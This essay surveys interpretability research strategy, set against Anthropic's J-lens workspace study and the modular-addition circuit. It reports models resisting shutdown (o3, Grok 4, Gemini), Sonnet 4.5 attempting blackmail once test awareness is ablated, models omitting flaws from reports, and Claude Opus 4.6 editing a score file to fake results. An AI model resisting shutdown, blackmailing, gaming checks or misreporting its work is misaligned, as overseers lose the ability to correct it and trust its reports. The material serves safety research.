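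The effect on behaviour also differs between models. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering to suppress evaluation awareness left one Nvidia model's measured self-preservation almost unchanged, while steering in the opposite direction reduced it from 56.7% to 39.9%. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it recognises a test, because it assumes the test measures strategic ability. In those cases, suppressing awareness would make Gemini look safer. The proxy task was a good one for Sonnet 4.5, but a developer would have to check the direction of the effect again for each new model.

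### Gemini and the shutdown command

The team did not need the model's internals for its second main case. The AI safety group Palisade Research had reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs so that it could finish a set of problems. This could be a sign that the model valued its own survival. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, the team looked for the cause of this behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

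Gemini worked in a simulated computer, where it ran a command to request each maths problem and had to submit all its answers at the end. On the third request, it was told that the next one would shut the machine down. Making that request would prevent it from submitting its answers. The team counted a run as compliant only if Gemini made the request as its next action, so a run in which it first tried to save its work counted as non-compliant. The team ran each version of the experiment 1,000 times.

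| What Gemini was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the answers are in | 100% |

The team found the decisive change by reading Gemini's reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply despite the warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress. The team therefore told it which instruction took priority. The same wording stopped two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, from resisting in 500 runs each. The team ended its investigation there because the simple methods had worked.

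The strategy post later described Gemini as "simply confused", but the study does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. It concludes that the models' behaviour depends too much on the wording for this experiment to measure such a preference. Gemini also may not have taken the threat seriously. In 89% of the non-compliant runs that included the warning, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

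*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's later paper covering more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, also found that wording mattered. But Palisade's clarified prompts did not end the resistance. xAI's Grok 4 went from resisting 93% of the time to 97% under the stricter instructions, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's prompts in its own setup and found them less effective than its own prompts. Ambiguous instructions therefore explain Gemini's behaviour well, but not Grok's.

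A commenter on the study thought it missed the worrying part, which was that Gemini had worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task and had acted to avoid one. Safety researchers have long expected this kind of reasoning from capable AI, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Developers can forbid one instance of it in a prompt, but they cannot list them all. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a model that avoids shutdown because of its particular task from a model that training has led to preserve itself whatever the task. The first kind of behavior is enough to explain the results. The commenter answered that this kind was the worry all along, since a model that thinks harder will notice that the same reasoning applies to more and more tasks.

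They agree on what happened. Changing the prompt showed what Gemini's behaviour depended on, the kind of causal finding that interpretability researchers usually seek with activation patching. But it could not show how much weight the model gives to staying switched on when nobody has told it what to prioritise.

Reading a model's reasoning does not always work either. *Why do models task game*, a 2026 investigation of models that fake success at coding tasks, includes tests in which a model must report on flawed work. Models often left out the flaw, but their reasoning contained no plan to mislead and typically contained a line like "Let me summarize what I've done." The researchers could not tell whether the model intended to deceive or was following a habit that happened to deceive. Under method minimalism, this is when a researcher should start looking for a better method.

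### Earlier demands for practical results

The team credits several people with making these points first, including Stephen Casper, who asked interpretability researchers in a 2023 critique for results that engineers could use. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went further that year in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, arguing that almost anything people want to do with interpretability could probably be done better without it.

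Segerie's examples were the field's best-known results. Supporters cited induction heads as evidence that interpretability could help people foresee sudden gains in ability, but researchers had discovered the sudden gain by measuring the model's performance during training and used circuits to explain it afterwards. The circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the Mary and John sentences offered no obvious way to detect deception. Segerie also rejected Olah's hope of checking a model's features one by one for danger. A feature that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous model or to one that is good at spotting dangerous objects. Danger comes from how the parts combine, so a complete list of harmless-looking features would be weak evidence that a model is safe.

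The shutdown study, one of the team's two cases, fits this critique. Prompts and written reasoning were enough, as Segerie would have predicted. The other case, the audit of Sonnet 4.5, is a counterexample, at least for now. Google DeepMind could think of no method likely to beat steering in that audit, because a model that can recognise machine-written text will detect most simple attempts to make a test realistic. But Segerie had asked whether steering counts as interpretability, and the team agrees that the audit used the model's internals mainly to control it.

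Potts defended the field against such sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, published in August 2025, but conceded the point about safety. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o becoming extremely sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit. Potts wrote that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests start to fail.

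The Sonnet 4.5 audit, later that year, was an early example of such a failure. Potts reached a different conclusion from Google DeepMind's. Potts wanted more concrete wins, but also wanted the field to put more into deep theory and rely less on AI safety as its justification.

### When the measure replaces the goal

Google DeepMind accepts that people can game a proxy task, often without meaning to. It gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". The detector would score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team recommends that researchers look for ways their proxy could differ from the real goal (the "North Star"), test on different data, and replace the task when progress on it no longer reflects progress towards that goal. This is sound advice, but it relies on the researchers'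 judgement because they cannot measure the goal directly.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit shows how awkward it can be to test research on a useful task. Lindsey told the team that several vectors completely stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it any more likely to blackmail, so reducing those mentions was too easy a target. Raising the rate of misaligned behaviour would have been a worse target, because the search would favour vectors that just make a model behave badly. The team had to optimise the first measure without optimising the second, and use judgement to decide what the vectors were doing. It had also started from an open question about what would happen rather than a task.

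*The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes a broader argument about two standards for judging research: how much it teaches about how a model works, and how well it changes what the model does. It argues that the second gradually crowds out the first, because work on internals continues only if it keeps beating simpler methods. The essay's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, in which one language model describes another's activations in words. The description may include reasoning that the activations never contained, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which words. The essay therefore questions whether the method gives either understanding or a reliable safety tool, and argues that researchers should commit to one aim or the other.

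The strategy post had already answered part of this. A proxy task can test understanding directly, as when researchers try to uncover a goal that someone else has trained into a model. When a project's main output is an explanation, the Google DeepMind team thinks beating simpler methods matters less, provided the explanation leads to a surprising prediction that comes true. But the team also thinks the field currently contributes to safety mostly through methods, because a fact about today's models seldom matters in itself. For work on methods, comparison with baselines is crucial. The essay is therefore right about where researchers face pressure. It disagrees with the team about whether today's understanding would have been worth having for its own sake, and so about whether that pressure is a trap.

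A good score can also leave it unclear what a tool has learned. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, a project that included Nanda, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to improve activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Their changes made the oracles considerably more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. They also warn that an oracle is hard to evaluate because it may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. It could then do well on a task without learning anything from the activations that the text did not already reveal.

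### Whether today's tasks will carry over

The procedure assumes that success on current models is evidence of success on later ones. Google DeepMind expects that if AGI comes soon, the first truly dangerous systems will be fairly similar to current language models. It adds that anyone who expects wildly different systems should be less enthusiastic about nearly all empirical safety research, not just this kind. Where no good proxy exists yet, it usually advises waiting. Its example in December 2025 was deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words, since nobody knew what such models would look like.

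One commenter doubted that current models were the best place to look for proxies. Prefill attacks may work today because models don't check for them, and a more capable model probably will. The commenter would rather build a model that can recognise prefill attacks and see which methods still work on it. A member of the team agreed that this could test one narrow, expected problem, but preferred a real example in a real model whenever one existed, as with Sonnet 4.5. In another exchange, about what would count as success, a critic wanted principled science that people could recognise as a solution before relying on it. A defender of the approach replied that monitoring and similar work might well prevent a catastrophe, though perhaps nobody could know that in advance.

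In July 2026 the team was still following its strategy and had more results. Shah and Farquhar report that it had helped to put probes into the production version of Gemini to detect misuse. Nanda had earlier told 80,000 Hours that probes were a "really boring technique" that worked. The team had also continued its investigations of suspicious behaviour, which it called model forensics, and had studied agents that quickly show safety researchers how a change in training alters a model's behaviour. Other Google DeepMind safety researchers were already using the work on agents. Casper and Segerie had asked for practical results of this kind. Shah and Farquhar give no figures for how much misuse the probes prevent or how they compare with simpler filters.

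The safety team's views on transfer are less settled. Shah and Farquhar write that progress on aligning current models should carry over to the systems that will greatly speed up AI research, because the two are probably similar enough. Yet in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, published the same month, Farquhar and Shah (2026) expect much of the work on current systems not to generalise to the ones that pose significant risks. They also admit that their focus on future systems has probably made them late to some opportunities with present ones. Both statements can be true if some projects transfer and others do not. Progress would then depend heavily on choosing the right projects, and nobody will learn how good the choices were until the later systems exist.

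The team has begun preparing for models that reason without words, which Shah and Farquhar call a key goal of its interpretability work. The wider group has examined DiffusionGemma, a Google model that generates text by a different process from ordinary language models, to see how much of its computation people can follow. Shah and Farquhar also plan to look for new ways to do model forensics without a readable chain of thought. The shutdown study would have been much harder on a model without one, because the team got its explanation by reading what Gemini wrote.

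## The case for exploring first and testing afterwards

Jack Lindsey, whose group at Anthropic ran the Sonnet 4.5 audit, explores first and tests afterwards, the reverse of the order Google DeepMind recommends. According to Google DeepMind, the five-person group picks an interesting question or an odd behaviour, then follows its curiosity, trying features, probes, steering and prefill attacks until it works out what is going on. Lindsey finds an objective task useful as a final check but not much help along the way, and is wary of focusing on one too much. Google DeepMind considers the group unusually successful at this kind of work.

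One of its projects began with the question "What is the Assistant?", the Assistant being the character a chatbot plays when it answers users. Christina Lu led the project in MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The team spent a month or two trying things without a definite goal, and eventually noticed that the first principal component, the direction along which a collection of activations varies most, seemed to represent the Assistant.

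Researchers can measure and control a direction. If v is the direction, scaled to length one, then v · h is how far an activation h lies along it. Replacing h with h + (c − v · h)v clamps that amount at a chosen value c. The team could then test whether clamping it high made the model harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safety training) and less prone to strange sycophancy, without making it less capable. Google DeepMind thinks the project might have gone nowhere if the team had started by looking for such tasks. That is plausible, since the team could not have planned to clamp a direction it had not yet found. But this is a judgement about one successful project, and people seldom write about projects that explored for two months and found nothing.

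### Newton, Darwin and Galileo

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, made a more general argument in a comment on Google DeepMind's post. Ngo expected that reasoning about theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years would steer people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Ngo also gave what he called a provocative version of the claim, that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin, before inventing their theories, trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world.

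The interpretability researcher David Bau made a similar point in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), using the history of the telescope. Around 1600, Venetian glassmakers did pragmatic work, grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo heard of a Dutch spyglass, built one from Venetian glass, and improved its magnification from three times to twenty. He showed the Venetian Senate ships fifty miles away, and the senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, with no practical reason to do so, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks language models offer a comparable chance, because they are a second example of intelligence that researchers can take apart. He wants researchers to ask what thinking, belief and meaning are, even if the answers have no use.

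A reader objected that Galileo was not idly curious, since he had long thought about the deepest questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and added that background to the essay. The corrected story supports exploration guided by a serious question, using tools that other people built for practical reasons. It gives weaker support to exploring without any direction.

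Famous discoveries also cannot show how often curiosity leads to a discovery, because people forget those who followed it and found nothing. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied to Ngo that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. Ngo answered that such work might reduce the risk from AI, but only with some luck, and that it can also do harm. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. Google DeepMind's team concedes that undirected science may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs. Its members disagree about how much of this science the field needs, but the team suspects there is already too much, because many researchers enjoy it most.

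### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, grew out of a question much like Bau's. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether language models had developed something that plays the role of the workspace in global workspace theory. This influential but disputed theory from neuroscience tries to explain why people can report and reason with only a small part of what their brains are doing. It proposes a small shared channel, the workspace, whose contents become available to many specialised processes at once. The researchers searched for representations that a model could put into words, and were surprised to find that these also had the other properties expected of a workspace.

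Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It starts from a tiny change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the later layers and shifts the final layer's stream at that position and all later ones. For very small changes the relationship is linear, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian describes it. The researchers averaged this matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

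J_ℓ = average over t, t′ ≥ t and prompts of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t).

The averaging matters because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes two things: the model's general tendency to talk about a concept, and whatever that prompt requires it to do with the concept. The average keeps the general tendency. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, rescale it, and apply W_U, the matrix with which the model turns its final vector into logits:

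lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

This gives a ranked list of the words that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output now or later. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The older logit lens applies W_U directly, without J_ℓ, so it assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same coordinates. It agrees closely with the J-lens in the last several layers. The J-lens gives readable words in earlier layers, although its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network.

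Each token also has its own direction at each layer, the matching row of W_U J_ℓ, which the researchers can use to edit an activation h. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measure how much of h lies along each of the two directions, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of h unchanged. If the columns of V are the two directions and V† is its pseudoinverse, the amounts are c = V†h. The new activation is h + V(σ(c) − c), where σ exchanges the two entries of c.

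### Five properties

The researchers tested for five properties that people associate with conscious access, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They took no position on whether the model has experiences.

| Property | Test | Would have counted against it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The model thinks of a sport; swap "soccer" for "rugby" | It still names soccer | It names rugby |
| Control on request | Ask the model to think about citrus fruit while it copies an unrelated sentence | The same words appear without the request | "Orange" tops the list; without a request, target words almost never appear |
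| Internal reasoning | Swap "spider" for "ant" in the question about legs | The answer stays at 8 | The answer becomes 6; 70% of swaps on 50 similar prompts work |
| Flexible use | Swap "France" for "China" in questions about capital, language and continent | Only one answer changes | All three change; across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 swaps work |
| Selectivity | Swap "Spanish" for "French" when the model has read a Spanish passage | Every task changes, or none does | It names French as the language but continues the passage in Spanish |

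Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the main rival explanation to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. If the word lists worked that way, editing them would not have changed the answers. The swaps did change the answers, which rules out that explanation for these tasks.

The first test is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had chosen their directions by how strongly they affect what the model says. So they built a second kind of vector for each concept, using the model's average activation when asked to talk about that concept. They split each vector into a part that 16 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, but swapping one concept for another along it put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials.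 Swapping along the remainder at equal strength did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers held the relevant J-lens amounts at their normal values.

A similar split on 90 reasoning prompts gave 61% for the J-lens part and 28% for the remainder. The same clamp reduced the remainder's figure to 6%. The researchers also worried that the "spider" direction might contain a little of the answer "8". If so, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping the answers. It took effect about 17% earlier, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the answer.

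The evidence for control on request is weaker. Asking the model to ignore a concept also brought the concept into the list, though less often than asking it to focus on the concept did. In some versions, just mentioning the concept had almost as strong an effect as telling the model to focus on it. Some of what looks like control may therefore be priming.

The results for flexible use varied by concept, with swaps working best for countries and badly for number words. The researchers suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or that the J-lens may have the wrong directions for them. Both explanations are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute, since a failed swap can always be blamed on the tool.

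A broader test is to remove the workspace's contents. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. The strongest version of this test reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but hardly affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. Accuracy on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working, as one would expect if the workspace normally holds intermediate results.

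One experiment did not depend on the lens. According to the theory, an ambiguous input should settle abruptly on one interpretation when it enters the workspace. The researchers mixed the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and gave the model the results. In early layers, the activation reflected the proportions of the mix. From about 38% of the way through the network, where the J-lens also starts to give meaningful words, it jumped to one country or the other. But the researchers do not claim that the model has the theory's full architecture. They did not find separate specialist modules, and information in a transformer moves forward through the layers without the brain's recurrent loops.

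### Why the J-space is not a vector space

The researchers use "J-space" to mean the set of activations that can be made by adding together at most k J-lens directions, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Geometrically, this set is a union of cones. Some readers took the name to mean a subspace, a separate part of the residual stream, but J-space isn't a vector space. Adding two of its points may require 50 directions, and reversing a point requires negative weights, so either operation can lead outside the set. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens directions together may span the entire stream.

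*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives this definition correctly, so the objection is mainly to what the name suggests. One commenter thought the researchers had found a very useful set of directions, but not a separate channel for conscious-like information. On this view, the swaps may not work on some tasks because those tasks use states that do not correspond to single words, or because the model has the information in more than one place. The Spanish passage fits this explanation as well as it fits the workspace theory, because the model may have several records of which language it is writing, and the swap may change only one of them.

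Another critic argued that a method built to find words a model might say will naturally find a buffer of words it is about to say. In a pre-release test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to do this, which Anthropic interpreted as a likely intention to make the false figures look plausible. The critic noticed that the lens's list of words also included "improved", which was the next word in the text, and thought the model was mostly predicting its own text. The critic also complained that Anthropic's summary omits the full paper's concession that the logit lens captures much of the same structure, though less reliably.

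The researchers accept that the lens can also find only concepts that a single token names, so it cannot show that the model's workspace consists of words. In the early workspace layers, the next layer amplified some SAE features even more strongly than J-lens directions, which they take as a sign that the lens captures only part of the workspace.

An outside tester gave Qwen2.5-7B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and kept only the cases where the model's written reasoning never mentioned the hint. The lens was no better than counting words in the transcript at detecting when the model had followed the hint, though the tester still thought it a good source of hypotheses. The test covered one small model and one kind of behaviour, so it is weak evidence about Claude, but it is a reason not to treat the lens's word lists as a reliable monitor yet.

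### Predictions about behaviour

The project ended with tests whose results make sense to someone who does not accept the theory. One used a blackmail scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The researchers ablated the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. As with the earlier steering audit, side effects are a possible concern. Tokens such as "fake" and "sham" may also relate to dishonesty, so removing their directions could affect the model's behaviour directly.

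The other test is a better example of what exploration can produce, because few people would have thought to try it without the theory. If a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, then training it on what it would say if interrupted should change what it does when nobody interrupts. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when it wasn't interrupted, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Ablating the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honest" largely reversed the improvement. A simpler explanation is that practice in talking about ethics makes a model behave better generally. The ablation result makes the workspace explanation more likely, but the ablation relies on the lens.

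### Sentences in place of single words

In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from 2026, one language model writes a description of an activation h, and a second tries to reconstruct h from the description alone, producing ĥ. Training rewards a small difference between h and ĥ. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, with text in place of the list of active features. The method is appealing because the second model could not reconstruct the activation unless the text carried real information about it.

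The text can carry that information and still be false. Suppose the first model always wrote "it suspects a test" when the activation represented no suspicion, and "it suspects nothing" when it did. If the second model learned the same reversed meanings, the reconstruction would be just as accurate, but every one of those descriptions would be wrong. A less extreme problem is that the second model may ignore some details, so the first can invent them without making the reconstruction less accurate. An invented detail may even improve the reconstruction if it is typical of the kind of text that produced the activation.

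*The pragmatic interpretability trap* presents a worrying case for safety, in which a description of an activation includes reasoning about being evaluated that the activation does not encode. Researchers need evidence other than the reconstruction score to check such a description. For example, they could edit the part of the activation that supposedly represents the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated, and see whether the model starts to treat the situation as real.

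### Two weeks of curiosity

Google DeepMind accepts that curiosity produces insights, but worries that researchers will spend months on satisfying but unimportant questions. It recommends starting with something that looks useful from several points of view, such as the computation of reasoning models or real cases of deception. It would avoid GPT-2 small without a convincing reason, because its quirks may not carry over to frontier models.

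The team then sets a time limit. It aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is working, and allows longer when experiments are slow. At least every few days, researchers should stop and ask what the main idea is and whether they have found anything. When the time is up, they should preferably talk to someone outside the project and look for a proxy task, even just a single prediction that isn't phrased purely in interpretability terms. If they find none and want to continue, they should set a second limit and not extend it.

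A project by Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin explored first and tested afterwards. They compared a reasoning model with its base model and found that the models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those in which the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. When they gave the base model the word "Wait", it could reconsider fairly well. They guessed that the base model already had this skill but was bad at using it at the right time. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to apply a steering vector for reconsidering. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

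A strict two-week limit might have stopped the Assistant project, which took a month or two to find its direction. Google DeepMind says the limit is meant to force a conscious decision about whether to continue, and that researchers can carry on if they see signs of progress. But when its researchers explored by reading through transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro, they found the work much less productive until they had a tentative goal.

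### Access and taste

Google DeepMind thinks Lindsey's group has good reasons to relax these rules, but doubts that they apply to many of its readers. The group is often among the first to study the internals of a new frontier model, and it can use private data such as training transcripts. Almost anything it looks at is new, so it has a good chance of finding something interesting. Someone exploring an open model that others have already studied is less likely to find something interesting and needs a deadline more.

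Access also affects who can check the results. Anthropic released code for the J-lens and helped set up a public demonstration on open models, but outsiders cannot repeat the experiments inside Claude. The effects seem to depend on the model. Swaps on two-step questions worked 54% of the time on the smaller Haiku 4.5, compared with 70% on Sonnet 4.5. If an experiment fails on a small open model, it may be hard to tell whether the theory is wrong or the model is too weak. One reader asked a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to think about ocean creatures during the first part of a sentence and land animals during the rest. The word lists shifted at roughly the right point, but they were noisy and the reader ran no controls.

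The other reason is research taste, which an explorer needs to decide which of many oddities is worth another week. Taste is hard to copy, and hard to identify from outside because a group that sees new models first would make some discoveries even with ordinary judgement. Google DeepMind suggests that researchers judge by their own results, and consider more focused projects if several rounds of exploration haven't confirmed anything interesting. Those projects can build the skills that make later exploration more productive.

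## How small a research question should be

Whether a project starts from a task or from curiosity, many researchers in the field prefer to ask small questions. For the Mary and John sentences, one such question is "Does this attention head stop responding when the second 'John' becomes 'Peter'?" It has a definite answer, so a researcher who guessed wrong can find out the same afternoon and try another idea. It is hard to be wrong about a broader question like "How does GPT-2 small keep track of people?", because almost any result would seem to help answer it. Being able to discover a mistake matters more than usual in a field without ground truth, because nobody will later supply the right answer and point out the error.

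The word "small" causes confusion because it can describe the model, the behaviour or the project. A small model has few weights, a narrow behaviour might be completing one type of sentence, and a short project ends within days or weeks. Research can be small in one of these ways without being small in the others. In the shutdown study, Google DeepMind asked a narrow question about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a very large model, and answered most of it with prompts. Other researchers have put substantial effort into a network with 432 weights and still cannot fully explain it.

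Researchers get quick answers and waste little effort on failures mainly by asking narrow questions and keeping projects short. Using a small model adds the chance of a complete explanation that they can check on every possible input.

### Addition as rotation

The classic success is a study of a small transformer that learned clock arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer network to add two numbers between 0 and 112 modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. The network quickly memorised the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs it was trained on, but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

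Nanda and colleagues found that the network represents numbers as angles. Given a whole number k, called a frequency, each number a sits on a circle at the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a makes k full turns and returns to the same point, so adding angles wraps around just as addition modulo 113 does.

Write α for the angle of a and β for the angle of b. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, supplies the coordinates of the two angles, meaning the cosine and sine of each. The attention heads and the MLP then combine these into the coordinates of the summed angle, following two identities from school trigonometry:

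cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The output weights compare the summed angle, θ = α + β, with the angle γ = w_k c of each candidate answer c:

cos(θ − γ) = cos θ cos γ + sin θ sin γ

The left side is cos(w_k(a + b − c)). For any given c, cos γ and sin γ are fixed numbers that the network can store as weights, so this step needs only multiplication by those weights and addition. The logit for c is roughly a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies the network uses.

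The sum is largest at the right answer because every cosine in it reaches its maximum of 1 there and nowhere else. A cosine equals 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which here requires k(a + b − c) to be a multiple of 113. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, a + b − c must itself be a multiple of 113, which makes c the right answer.

A single frequency would be enough in principle, but whatever k is, some wrong answer scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998, just below the right answer's score of 1. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so when the network adds several cosines together, only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

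A modulus of 7 is small enough to work through by hand. Take 5 + 4, where the right answer is 2. With k = 1, each step is about 51.4°. The number 5 is at 257.1°, with cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 is at 205.7°, with cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The identities give

cos: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

sin: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97

These are the coordinates of 102.9°, which is where the number 2 sits. Comparing them with the coordinates of 2 gives a score of 1, and comparing them with those of 3 gives 0.62. Repeating this for every candidate and for k = 2 and k = 3 gives the following scores:

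| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The right answer leads by 0.38 with k = 1 alone and by 3.5 with all three frequencies. The wrong answers then tie because a modulus of 7 has only three distinct frequencies and the sum includes them all. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of 56 frequencies, so its wrong answers had unequal scores.

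### Why people believed the account

The weights contained the structure the account requires. The embedding had sizeable components at only six frequencies, and the later parts of the network used five of them. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five, almost entirely determined how the MLP's neurons affected the logits. When Nanda and colleagues read the neurons' activations along these directions, they found the cosines and sines of w_k(a + b), which explained 93% to 98% of the variation. A simple single-frequency formula also described 433 of the 512 neurons well.

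The researchers then tested their explanation by replacing or removing parts of the network's computation. Replacing the activations of those 433 neurons with the formulas raised the loss, the penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions, by only 3%. Replacing the logits with a sum of five cosine terms reduced the loss to about a fifth of its original value, so the explanation gave better predictions than the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly hurt performance, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network perform worse than uniform guessing.

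This comes close to knowing the whole mechanism, and it explained how a gradual change inside the network produced a sudden jump in accuracy. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage of training. It began to build the Fourier method after about 1,400 passes and had mostly finished by 9,400, while its accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped afterwards, as weight decay, a pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

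The success also had limits. The researchers needed the finished network's frequencies to make these measurements, and they could not predict when a jump would come. The analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though the network does only one thing.

### Doubts about toy tasks

By September 2025 Nanda no longer recommended this kind of project. He thought researchers had already shown that networks trained on algorithmic tasks are sometimes interpretable, and that these networks are so artificial that more detailed findings about them probably won't generalise. Google DeepMind is wary of toy models and model organisms (models that researchers train to have a known property), as it is of GPT-2 small. It thinks projects that use them can be excellent, but it expects them to have a more convincing North Star and proxy task than work on a frontier model.

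Defenders of small models think researchers should start with models they can understand completely. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* wanted the field to go back to one-layer models, understand them fully, and only then move to two layers and then four. Gao's own plan follows the same logic at a larger scale, using weight-sparse transformers to build an interpretable GPT-1 as a step towards an interpretable GPT-2.

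In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, turned the argument into a challenge with *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. ARC thinks the ambitious side of the field has spent too much effort on partly understanding extremely complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones. It argues that researchers who hope to explain a model with billions of weights should first find it easy to explain one with a few hundred.

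ARC also has a definite standard for an explanation. Someone who understands why a network is accurate should be able to estimate its accuracy from the weights, without running it on examples. The test is whether this estimate is closer to the true accuracy than one from random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. A bad explanation produces a bad estimate, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation is satisfying.

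A stricter test, surprise accounting, counts, in bits, how much luck the explanation leaves unaccounted for. A yes-or-no check of the weights that could equally have gone either way adds one bit. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no more than the bits of selection that training applied to produce the network.

ARC has worked longest on networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. They are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a small memory h as they go:

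h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh h_t + W_hi x_t)

Here x_t is the current number, the two W's are weight matrices, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A third matrix turns the final memory into a logit for each position.

| Numbers in the list | Weights | Accuracy | ARC's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Complete |
| 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

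With two numbers, the network only has to find the smaller one. ReLU makes the difference between its two logits piecewise linear, so the plane of possible inputs divides into wedges, and within each wedge the difference has the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁. ARC checked the wedges one at a time. In most of them the answer is always right, but in two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal and instead differ by about one part in 2,048. The resulting wrong answers account almost exactly for the measured error rate. The checks take about 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the selection that training applied.

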